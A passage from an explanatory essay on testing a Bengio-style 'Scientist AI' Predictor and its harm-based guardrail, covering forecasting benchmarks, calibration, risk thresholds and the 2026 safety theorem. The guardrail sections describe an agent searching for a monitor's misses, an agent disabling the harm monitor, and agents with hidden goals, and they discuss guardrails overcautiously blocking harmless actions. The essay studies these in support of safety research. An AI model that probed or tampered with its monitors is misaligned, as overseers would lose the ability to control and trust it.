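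A second objection is that participants can score well on the market questions by copying the recent market price they are shown for each one. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that doing so would score 70.9 on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. In August the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it after Dominus corrected for running so many tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. The superforecasters saw prices too, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair to them. But the result implies less for a Scientist AI, because most open scientific questions have no market price to start from.

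The forecasting platform Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. It compares a team of its professional forecasters ("Pros") with a team of the best AI bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question for each season in which Metaculus compared the teams. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
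|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The spring comparison used 99 questions. The bots did slightly worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0), and better on numerical ones (+3.5), though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Individual Pros still have an edge, as four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the summer. But The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, in early September.

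Models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 yes-or-no questions from nine domains, such as whether UK economic growth would exceed a certain figure. The models had to forecast as if it were 1 July 2026, and could search only material published before then. On the same 0–100 index, without ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.5. GPT-6 Astra's calibration error was 0.058, about half of Claude Opus 5.5's 0.110.

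Some of the measured calibration error is noise, because there were so few questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster spread 287 forecasts evenly over ten groups, chance alone would produce a calibration error of about 0.06. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore consistent with good calibration, while Claude Opus 5.5 was probably miscalibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) puts superforecasters' calibration error at roughly 0.03 to 0.05, but on other questions, and such comparisons are loose because difficulty varies so much. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) points out that an event can be highly uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before.

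The most accurate model in the test had a squared error only about 31% lower than always answering 50% would give. That may be close to the best anyone could have done, since the leading models were about as accurate as market prices on the 54 questions that had them.

### Training that rewards calibration

Companies often train models by rewarding correct answers. If a wrong answer is penalized no more than "I don't know", the model scores best by always guessing and gains nothing by reporting uncertainty. Using the Brier score as the penalty removes this incentive to guess, because the model then scores best by reporting the probability it actually assigns to its answer.

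Wang and colleagues tested two models trained to return calibrated probabilities, JEV 1.13.0 and StartLux-Decision 27B. Both scored close to 50 on the index, little better than always answering 50%. But neither could search for information, so their scores don't show that the training failed. Searching improved accuracy for all eight other models and calibration for seven of them. Such training can teach a model to express uncertainty when it lacks facts, but the model still needs those facts to make useful forecasts.

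Unlike other companies, the developers of a Scientist AI can't release ten versions of their Predictor and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, because that would violate consequence invariance. Bengio and colleagues require them to choose between versions using only measurements on the fixed dataset. Testing the Predictor on questions about past events held out from that dataset is safer, because its answers can't influence those events.

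### Checking the posterior on simulated data

The Predictor may forecast well without having found the posterior, because several errors can cancel out. Simulation-based calibration is a more direct check. A program draws a hidden value from the prior, generates data from it, and gives only the data to the network. In the coin example, the hidden value is the coin's probability of heads and the data are ten tosses. The tester then draws nine values from the network's posterior and counts how many are below the hidden value.

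If the posterior is right, the true value is like another draw from it, so every count from 0 to 9 is equally likely. In 10,000 runs, each should come up about 1,000 times. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value will too often lie outside all nine draws, and the counts will pile up at 0 and 9. If they are too wide, the counts will cluster in the middle. A simpler version of the test, interval coverage, checks whether the network's 90% intervals contain the true value in 90% of runs. Hermans and colleagues used interval coverage to find overconfident posteriors.

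A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes both tests perfectly, because the true values come from the prior. Testers must therefore also compare the network's log score with that of the exact posterior, which they can calculate in fictional worlds with 20 yes-or-no facts.

Those worlds are also the place to measure epistemic caution, the property Bengio and colleagues care about most here. They choose a level $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and count a query as a failure if

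$$Q > 1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P_n < 1 - \rho, \qquad \text{or} \qquad Q < \tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P_n > \rho$$

With $\rho = 0.02$, a Predictor fails on a query if it answers below 1% when the posterior is above 2%, or above 99% when the posterior is below 98%. A Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every $\rho$, the share of queries in use on which it fails approaches zero as training continues.

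For a real Predictor, which has had finite training, developers can set a target such as "at most 1 failure in 10,000 queries". This target is an average over expected queries, so errors on rare questions hardly affect it, just as they hardly affect the training penalty. A Predictor that always answers 50% also meets the target, because it is never confident, so caution is only useful when the Predictor also has a good log score.

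Caution also doesn't guarantee that the answers match the world. In the example of the 30 accidents, the Predictor answered 1% and accidents happened 3% of the time. If the posterior was 3%, the Predictor failed to be cautious at $\rho = 0.025$. But if the posterior was also 1%, because the data contained no evidence of the danger, the Predictor made no mistake by this definition.

### What incoherent answers reveal

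Outside small worlds, nobody can calculate the posterior, but the posterior must obey the rules of probability, so it is possible to detect some errors without knowing the right answer. In the earlier example, the Predictor gave 70% to "C lowers blood pressure" and 45% to "C does not lower blood pressure". If it bet at those odds, it would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if C works and 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if C doesn't. It would spend $1.15 and get back $1 whether or not C works.

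The size of the inconsistency also sets a minimum for the error. The two answers add up to 15 points more than 100%, so at least one of them must be 7.5 points or more from the posterior. Subtracting 7.5 points from each gives 62.5% and 37.5%, which lowers the sum of the two Brier penalties by 0.011 whether or not C works. A tester can therefore prove that the original answers were worse without running a trial.

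Other checks link more statements. The probability that C works must equal the average of its probabilities when another statement is true and when it is false, weighted by how likely each case is. The probability of an accident within a year can't be lower than the probability of one within a month. A current forecast must also equal the average of the possible forecasts after new evidence, weighted by how likely each is (the martingale property). A program could generate millions of such checks, and they need no labels, so developers could run them on every subject the Predictor covers.

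The method gives only a minimum error, since the prior would also pass every check. This is more of a concern when the Predictor is trained on an objective that penalizes inconsistency, because it may learn to pass the kinds of checks it trained on. Testers should keep some types of check out of training.

### Unfamiliar subjects

The next step is to repeat all this on questions unlike those in training. Overall averages hide large differences between subjects. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the models averaged 63.2 on health questions but 49.8 on weather and 49.1 on culture, both slightly worse than always answering 50%. On 76 of the 287 questions, their average score was worse than that, with or without search. Some of these errors came from published sources. For one film, every published box-office forecast was too high, so searching returned the same mistake.

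The best human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026. In the summer they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. One such surprise is weak evidence of poor calibration. Dozens in the same direction would be stronger evidence, but they may all come from one mistaken assumption, and would then count as little more than one failure. A forecaster can be well calibrated across many subjects and still be badly wrong about everything that depends on such an assumption.

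A Scientist AI would suit tests of this kind because its developers train it from scratch on dated records. They could train a small version only on material from before 2010, for example, and ask it about later discoveries, which would let them check 15-year forecasts immediately. The same experiment is difficult with an existing language model because its training data already covers those discoveries.

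### Predicting what an action will cause

Forecasting competitions mostly test predictions of what will happen, whereas scientists and guardrails need predictions of what would happen if someone acted. The two can differ sharply. If a hospital gives C only to its sickest patients, those who take it will die more often than those who don't, even if C helps. Learning that a patient is taking C therefore lowers our estimate of their chance of survival, even though deciding to give them C may improve that chance. Statisticians write the decision to give C as $\text{do}(\text{C})$, and the Predictor has to learn to treat queries about such decisions differently from ordinary ones.

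AI systems that are good at forecasting may not be good at conditional questions, such as "if X happens, how likely is Y?" According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new benchmark. Conditional questions are also only a step towards causal ones, because X may predict Y without causing it if the two share a cause.

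Causal predictions are hard to test because history happens only once. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing, play on many times and compare the predicted effect of the change with its actual effect. AutumnBench, a 2025 benchmark, takes a related approach with small grid worlds. A system explores a world without any reward, then has to predict hidden parts of it, plan actions or notice that its rules have changed. People outperformed the frontier models of the time, but those models are now well out of date. Astral Codex Ten mentions no results from Freeciv yet, so the causal skill of the latest models is much less certain than their forecasting skill.

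Neither kind of game shows how well a system would answer questions about medicine or politics. Randomized trials offer a real test for medicine, since chance decides who gets the treatment. Developers could withhold the results of many trials from the system, especially those that overturned what earlier observational studies had suggested. A Predictor that had confused the two kinds of query would predict the results that the observational studies had suggested.

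### Risks too rare to observe

Some of the most important probabilities are so low that the event may never happen during testing. If the chance of an event is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit of about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Supporting the claim that a risk is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no events, or about 4,700 if one event occurs. For a risk below one in a million, it takes about three million trials with no events. The check of 30,000 factual records in the training data used the same rule.

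The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 test queries are variations on 30 scenarios, and the variations of each scenario succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 10%.

Testing a neural network on a random sample of cases can limit how often we should expect it to fail on similar cases, even without a theory of how it works. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that testing can't justify any confidence about new cases, because nobody has a manageable theory of the network. He compares it to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, he says, we know only that it works for those 120. But if the tests were a random sample of the multiplications people will ask it to do, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 2.5% of them. Worden is right about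 cases the sample doesn't represent. The bound doesn't apply if users start asking about larger numbers, or if an opponent looks for wrong entries.

One way to test a small probability is to break it into larger ones. Suppose the Predictor estimates a 0.1% chance of a dangerous laboratory leak by multiplying a 5% chance of a faulty seal, a 10% chance that the alarm then fails, and a 20% chance that nobody notices in time. If those estimates are right, testing 1,000 cases of each step should produce about 50, 100 and 200 failures, enough to detect a threefold error in any of them. Smaller errors still multiply. If each step is really 1.5 times as likely as predicted, the leak is about 3.4 times as likely. The calculation also leaves out any route to a leak that nobody has thought of.

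### Statements that never resolve

Rare events can at least be observed in principle, but many of the statements a Scientist AI has to judge will never be confirmed or refuted. Suppose an employee copies a customer database the night before resigning. She may have meant to steal it, or she may always make backups. If both explanations fit everything that anyone will ever observe, a Predictor that gives theft a 5% probability and one that gives it 40% will make the same forecasts about all observable events, so no scoring rule can show which probability is more accurate.

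Bengio and colleagues accept that intentions, thoughts and beliefs are generally unobservable, but they argue that the posterior probability of an intention is still a definite number, fixed by the prior, the data and Bayes' rule. The statement "the posterior probability that she meant to steal it is below 10%" is therefore mathematically true or false, and a system with enough computing power could in principle work out which. This gives the Predictor a clear target, but testers can't check its answer because they can't do the calculation either. And in a case like this one, where the evidence is equally likely whether or not she meant to steal it, the answer comes entirely from the prior. Even if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, testers wouldn't learn whether the prior was reasonable.

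Only indirect tests remain, and the best use cases where someone knows the intention. Experimenters can tell some participants in a negotiation to deceive their partners, then ask the Predictor to identify them from the transcripts. They can run the same test with AI agents trained to pursue a hidden goal. Developers could also hold back confessions, leaked messages and court records from training, then check whether the Predictor assigned high probabilities to the intentions they reveal. Each source has its own bias. Participants in experiments have little at stake, and court records include only schemers who were caught. A Predictor could do well on all of these tests and still underestimate people or AI systems that hide their intentions better.

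Much of this work is engineering. Developers can already score forecasts, run simulations and generate consistency checks in large numbers, and they can avoid most of the wait for outcomes by testing on past events. They could reasonably call a Predictor's ordinary forecasts trustworthy if it stayed calibrated for probabilities down to about 1% on several fields withheld from training, stayed coherent on types of check absent from its training, and came close to the exact posterior in small worlds. No comparable standard exists for probabilities about hidden intentions. Nobody knows how to use success on known cases to put a limit on the error for unknown ones, and finding a method would be a research result. Until then, a user who acts on such a probability is relying on the prior and the training, with only partial evidence that either is sound.

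## Building a guardrail from predicted harm

The guardrail withholds an output if releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, people describe the harm in ordinary words, such as "a patient dies" or "people can no longer shut the system down". The Predictor estimates the probability of that harm with and without the output. When the guardrail checks an AI agent, the output is an action the agent proposes.

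### The rule for a single output

The rule measures the rise in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. If $H$ is the harm, $c$ the context and $q$ the answer, the rise is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q\big(H \mid c, \text{do(release } q)\big) - \operatorname{logit} Q\big(H \mid c, \text{do(abstain)}\big)$$

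The scaffold withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$. If the answer lowers the risk, $\Delta$ counts as zero.

Suppose an answer would raise the probability of a harm from 0.1% to 0.3%. The log-odds rise by 1.10, from −6.91 to −5.81, so a scaffold that withholds answers when the rise exceeds a threshold of 0.5 would withhold this one. With the same 0.1% starting point, it would allow an answer that raised the probability to at most about 0.165%.

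For small probabilities, the rise in log-odds depends almost entirely on the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so the rule allows smaller percentage-point increases for rare harms than for common ones. With the same threshold, it allows an answer that raises a risk from 10% to 15%, which is 25 times the percentage-point increase that the scaffold blocked in the first example. Developers who care about the number of victims may want a second limit, in percentage points. The rule would also block an answer that raises a risk from one in a billion to two in a billion. Bengio and colleagues treat every probability below a fixed floor as equal to the floor, mainly to avoid infinite log-odds. A floor of one in a million would let this answer through.

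The rule needs very accurate estimates. If the true probabilities are 0.1% and 0.3%, and the Predictor estimates them as 0.2% and 0.25%, each estimate is off by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the estimated rise is only 0.22, so the scaffold releases the answer. Errors that affect both estimates equally mostly cancel out, but developers can't count on that, and checking such small risks takes thousands of trials. The 2026 paper therefore recommends a cautious threshold and requires that training give substantial weight to questions about harm. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues also suggested a stricter threshold whenever the Predictor is unsure of its own estimate.

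Bengio told 80,000 Hours that society should decide how much risk to accept, which is not a technical question, and that the threshold should depend on the kind of harm.

### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

The Predictor's estimate is an average over many theories, so the true risk may be much higher. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues looked for an estimate that the true risk would rarely exceed in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows who. If the committee votes, it may approve a harmful action because the member who is right is in the minority. If it instead follows the member who predicts the most harm, the true risk can't be higher than that member's estimate.

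Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the method has to leave out the far-fetched ones. Suppose an AI agent wants to install a software update at a hospital, and there are three theories about the update:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted risk of an outage |
|---|---|---|
| The update works | 90% | 0.1% |
| It conflicts with older machines | 8% | 4% |
| It contains malicious code | 2% | 60% |

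The average risk is 1.6%. The cautious method considers the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a set fraction (the cutoff) of the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones. With a cutoff of 0.05, it keeps the second theory, because 8% is more than 0.05 × 98% = 4.9%, and drops the third, because 2% is less than 0.05 × 100% = 5%. The estimated risk is then 4%. With a cutoff of 0.01, it also keeps the third theory, and the estimate rises to 60%.

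Bengio and colleagues proved that if the cutoff is below $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate is at least as high as the true risk at all times and for all actions. This requires that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero and that the posteriors are exact. The observations don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. A second result needs no cutoff but assumes independent observations from a fixed source. It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and risk, which here is the malicious-code theory. Its guarantee holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

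The experiment tested both methods on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The payouts depended on a hidden rule, one of 1,024 that were equally likely at first. If a payout went above a limit, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the agent's pursuit of high payouts conflicted with safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 pulls, and the results cover 10,000 episodes.

With a cutoff near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With a cutoff near 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. With cutoffs in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average. The game violates the assumptions of the method for independent observations, which was about as restrictive as a very low cutoff. Since each rule had a prior of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee required a cutoff below 0.00005, and the theorem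 gave no guarantee for cutoffs above about 0.001. With high cutoffs, the guardrail also usually underestimated the risk of the actions for which accuracy mattered most, those with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

Blocking too much could be a far worse problem for a Scientist AI, because each bit in a theory's description halves its prior. If the true theory takes 100 bits, a 95% guarantee requires a cutoff below about 4 × 10^−32. Another theory could match the true one on everything so far but also predict that tomorrow's update will cause a disaster. If the extra prediction takes 60 bits, this theory is about 10^−18 times as probable as the true one, so it stays on the list. No past data can remove it, because both theories fit the data equally well. The guardrail would block the update, along with any other action for which somebody could write a similar prediction.

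The 2024 paper lists this overcaution as an open problem and suggests that demonstrations of harmless behaviour by a mentor might help. It also notes that a complete theory of the world is too large for these calculations and proposes using partial explanations instead, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. The Explainer could supply these explanations, but the theorem doesn't yet cover them.

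The 2026 rule uses the average, so the 2024 bound doesn't apply to it. For rare harms, though, the average is already quite cautious. If the risk without the update is 0.1%, a theory with a posterior of 0.1% that predicts certain disaster raises the average to about 0.2%. The natural log of the risk then rises by about 0.69, which is enough to block the update at a threshold of 0.5.

### Small risks that add up

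In the slot-machine experiment, one guardrail used the true probabilities, which a real guardrail wouldn't know. With a limit of 10% per action, the machine still exploded often, because limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 93%.

The 2026 rule has the same weakness. Suppose a system releases 100 answers and each raises the log-odds of the same harm by 0.05, a tenth of the threshold. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 5, and a risk of 0.1% becomes about 13%. A mental-health chatbot could cause harm this way over hundreds of conversations if each reply left a user slightly more vulnerable.

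Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold, $A_{\text{safe}}$, which limits how much the system may raise the log-odds of harm over the whole period of use, compared with a system that never answers. The rule for single outputs doesn't ensure that the system stays within this limit, even with a perfect Predictor, so they have to assume that a guardrail with the exact posterior would do so.

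The paper suggests treating $A_{\text{safe}}$ as a budget that each release partly uses up, but leaves the method to future work. The simplest version divides the budget equally, so a total of 0.5 over 100 releases allows 0.005 each. One answer could then raise a 0.1% risk only to 0.1005%, and the Predictor would have to detect a difference in risk of five in a million.

Another option is a running total, which doesn't reserve any of the budget for harmless answers. But estimates contain noise, and the rule counts a negative change as zero. If the Predictor's estimates for harmless answers are off by +0.01 half the time and −0.01 the other half, the total grows by 0.005 per answer on average, and a budget of 0.5 would run out after about 100 harmless answers. Counting the negative changes would fix this, but a system could then offset a dangerous answer by first giving many helpful ones.

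Developers could also reset the budget for each conversation or each day. But with a budget of 0.5 per day, the log-odds could rise by 5 in ten days, which brings back the 13% risk.

All these schemes assume that the effects add up, which may be false. Two answers that reveal the same fact do little more harm than one. Two halves of a dangerous recipe may be harmless until somebody combines them. The scaffold can include earlier queries in the context, so that the Predictor evaluates the second half given the first. That doesn't help if two people each ask for one half and the scaffold can't detect that they are working together. A useful budget needs a theorem that relates single releases to total risk under realistic conditions, and nobody has proved one for this design.

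### When withholding does harm

The rule treats silence as the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine is dangerous for a child, and the guardrail's definition of harm covers only deliberate poisoning. The scaffold might withhold the answer because a few people could misuse it, without counting the children harmed when their parents don't know the dose. A broader definition that includes accidental poisoning would fix this case.

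Agents raise a harder problem, because doing nothing can be the worst action available. For example, a self-driving car heading for a wall might have a 90% chance of a serious crash if it does nothing, 60% if it swerves and 2% if it brakes. The rule allows both swerving and braking, since each is safer than doing nothing. It should instead compare each action with a good default, which here is braking. Developers have to choose that default for each use. The 2025 proposal suggests handing rejected decisions to a simpler AI with narrow limits, or to people. But a person may need minutes to respond, which is too slow when the car has less than a second to act.

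### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also do harm by making itself come true. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if customers see a low forecast, but a 90% chance if they see a forecast of 50% or more, because they will rush to withdraw their money. Both 5% and 90% are then accurate forecasts. The design looks for values of $q$ that satisfy

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \text{do(release } q)\big)$$

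Here $y$ is the statement "the bank fails" and $x$ is the rest of the query. If the harm in question is a bank failure, the scaffold would pick the safer value, 5%. The Predictor doesn't make this choice, which matters because a system that can choose among accurate forecasts could steer events without ever being wrong.

Sometimes no published forecast can be correct. Suppose a traffic forecast below 50% leads to a jam 80% of the time, while a forecast of 50% or higher keeps enough drivers away to reduce this to 20%. Every possible forecast is then wrong by at least 30 percentage points, because the drivers' reaction changes abruptly at 50%. If the chance of a jam instead fell at a constant rate from 80% to 20% as the forecast rose from 0% to 100%, a forecast of 50% would be correct.

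Another method in the 2025 proposal is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This gives the bank a single forecast of, say, 5%, but the number may be wrong once customers read it. The premise of the question can also conflict with what the system knows about the world. If the premise has a probability of zero, Bayes' rule no longer determines an answer, so the proposal has the guardrail reject impossible premises, and very improbable ones when harm could result.

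An older idea is to restrict what a system can output. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a "low-bandwidth" oracle, a question-answering AI that can only choose from a short list of answers believed to be safe. A Scientist AI that rounded its probabilities to the nearest 10% would have only 11 possible answers. Rounding would leave less room for manipulation, but it would make the system useless for estimating small risks, and the system could still give either bank forecast.

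### Defining harm in words or in formulas

People have to define a harm before the Predictor can estimate its probability, and ordinary language is vague. Suppose a guardrail must prevent "manipulation of voters", and an agent wants to publish a leaflet that is accurate but one-sided. The Predictor might give 80% probability to the reading that only false statements are manipulation, and 20% to a reading that includes misleading selections of facts. If the leaflet almost certainly counts as manipulation on the second reading, the estimated risk is about 20%, and the scaffold blocks the leaflet.

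Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system should respond to vagueness by becoming less certain and therefore more likely to reject an action. However, when the starting risk is low, even a very improbable reading of the definition of harm can block a harmless action. The system can also allow a harmful action, because it doesn't count harms that nobody included in the definition. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a definition able to withstand determined efforts to get around it might amount to a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what people intend.

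An especially awkward ambiguity is whether harm means "harm occurred" or "the monitoring system recorded harm". Both readings fit the past equally well as long as the monitor works, but an agent that disables the monitor causes harm only on the first reading. The cautious method of 2024 can keep both readings on its list, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if the "harm occurred" reading treats tampering as harmful. Once the agent has tampered successfully, the false records become evidence for the wrong reading.

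The alternative is to define harm mathematically and prove that a system avoids it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems with three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The world model needs only enough detail for the task, but it should cover every effect that matters for the specification and overestimate the danger where it has to simplify.

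This offers proof, which the Scientist AI guardrail lacks. If engineers have an accurate model of a power grid, a proof can cover every state the grid can be in, including untested ones. But the proof is only as good as the model and the specification. Bengio objects that nobody can write a formula for harm in areas that involve people and society. Worden argues that a guardrail's world model must include the social world, and that engineers should build it from explicit symbols instead of a neural network so that they can prove things about it. Meeting both requirements would take a model of society that engineers can prove things about, and nobody knows how to build one.

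The most prominent attempt to put verified world models into practice has moved towards narrower problems. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, hoping to show that powerful AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that such AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why the agency had cancelled a competition to fund a specialist machine-learning team. He expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway because they were improving so fast.

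ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on verifying software, hardware and control systems, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027. One planned demonstration is a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

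The two approaches are more compatible than the debate about formulas suggests. Ammann wants specifications that can limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, which is the same comparison the 2026 rule makes. A verified firewall could restrict what an agent can reach, while a Scientist AI could judge actions that nobody has a formal model for, such as sending a persuasive email.

### How capable the guardrail must be

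Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail should be at least as capable as the AI it checks, because a smarter agent could find actions that a weaker guardrail wrongly approves. But he also said that a guardrail needs less computing power than an agent because it specializes in predicting harm. He agreed completely with Rob Wiblin that even a much less intelligent model would be useful as an independent judge. Wiblin's example was Anthropic's use of its Mythos model to monitor Mythos itself. Such a monitor is as smart as the agent but may share any hidden goal the agent has.

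These positions are compatible because they concern different threats. Suppose a guardrail misses 1% of harmful actions. If an agent proposes a harmful action by mistake, the action gets through 1% of the time. If the agent can try 300 different versions, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one succeeds 95% of the time. Stopping the agent after three rejections reduces this to about 3%, unless the agent learns from the rejections or can predict them. A weaker judge can therefore catch many accidents, but it offers much less protection against an agent that searches for the judge's mistakes.

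Bengio considers the fully adversarial case hopeless, since every neural network makes some mistakes. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit areas where the guardrail is unreliable. LawZero can't do this for its first planned product, which attaches to agents that other companies have trained.

A weak guardrail can be safe if it recognizes and rejects actions it doesn't understand, but it may then be too restrictive to use. If it wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, an agent will complete a 20-step task without a false alarm only 36% of the time. At 1%, that rises to 82%. An agent that writes long, unfamiliar programs would trigger more false alarms, and its users would be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking. The guardrail therefore has to understand the actions it judges about as well as the agent does, though it can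 be weaker elsewhere. Until a guardrail can do that, an independent judge is best used alongside the monitors companies already have.

A convincing test would have to count both the harmful actions the guardrail approves and the harmless ones it blocks. Developers could use past incidents kept out of training, mixed with ordinary actions. They should repeat the test with agents that can see earlier rejections. To test total risk, they could run thousands of actions in simulated worlds where they can calculate the true probability of harm, and check whether the total stays within the budget.

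With a good Predictor, the rule for single outputs takes a few lines of code, and choosing defaults and thresholds for a particular use is ordinary safety engineering. A narrow guardrail with human backup could therefore be useful well before the theory is complete. A guarantee for long-running use will require new research to control total risk and to limit how many harmless actions the guardrail blocks.

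## Checking the argument that training will not produce a dangerous predictor

The guardrail can block only the harms that the Predictor predicts. If training produced a Predictor that consistently underestimated a certain harm, the scaffold would release answers that led to it. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety theorem limits the probability that training produces such a Predictor. The proof is a few lines long, and nearly all the difficulty is in its assumptions, which nobody has tested on a trained system.

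### What the theorem proves

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it with its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$, the limit for the whole period of use. The rise counts whatever its cause, whether a blind spot or a hidden goal. They measure it with the exact posterior, so a harm doesn't count if the data contain no evidence of it.

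They sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, the score that training tries to reduce. Training starts from a network with random weights, so each band has some share of dangerous Predictors before training begins. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest of these shares. Training can then raise the share within a band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on the factor by which it does so, in any band and at any step. Here is an invented example with three bands:

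| Loss | Dangerous share before training | Dangerous share after training | Training runs that end here |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 10% |
| Medium | 4 in a billion | 40 in a billion | 30% |
| Low | 2 in a billion | 200 in a billion | 60% |

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is 4 in a billion, from the medium band. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 100, from the low band. The chance that a training run produces a dangerous Predictor is the average of the third column, weighted by the fourth, or about 132 in a billion. No entry in the third column can exceed 100 × 4 = 400 in a billion, so the average can't either. With $\nu_t$ for the distribution of Predictors after $t$ steps, $A$ for the dangerous ones and $B$ for a band, the whole proof is

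$$\nu_t(A) = \sum_B \nu_t(A \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \le \sum_B C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}\,\nu_t(B) = C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$$

The upper limit on the probability holds even when it is too high to be useful. If training made every Predictor in the low-loss band dangerous, $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be 500 million and the limit would be 200%.

LawZero describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, but the paper gives no number. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice. For $R_{\text{shell}}$, this is because the low-loss bands contain only random networks that happen to predict well without any training, and nobody will ever draw one by chance.

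The largest share may also come from a band where training is unlikely to end. Suppose the Predictor serves as a chatbot's guardrail. An untrained network that answers 50% to every question estimates the same risk with and without a given reply, so the guardrail detects no increase and approves everything. If the chatbot is harmful, nearly all the Predictors in that network's band could be dangerous, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be close to 1. A refined version in the paper's appendix avoids this by treating each band separately and weighting it by how likely training is to end there.

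Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses the exact posterior. This result doesn't apply to any network with finite training.

### Why training must ignore consequences

In a talk, Bengio used Go to explain why dangerous Predictors should be rare. If about one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves to win, a random player wins with probability 10^−200. Yet programs learn to win at Go because their training rewards winning. The rarity of dangerous Predictors is therefore a protection only if training doesn't reward them, which consequence invariance is supposed to ensure.

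LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who can make his forecast of a World Cup match come true by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. Training that scored a Predictor on what happened after people read its answers would similarly reward it for influencing events to match those answers. Bengio also rules out a version in which the Predictor only simulates the effects of a biased answer and training rewards it for the future errors that answer would avoid. One way to prevent this is to train the Predictor's beliefs about the past first, then train its forecasts to follow from those beliefs without changing them.

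Under the formal definition, training is consequence-invariant if swapping the labels of any two futures that the prior treats as equally probable changes nothing in training except those labels. Such swaps don't affect the exact posterior, but they also don't affect a Predictor that always answers 50%, so consequence invariance doesn't make a Predictor accurate.

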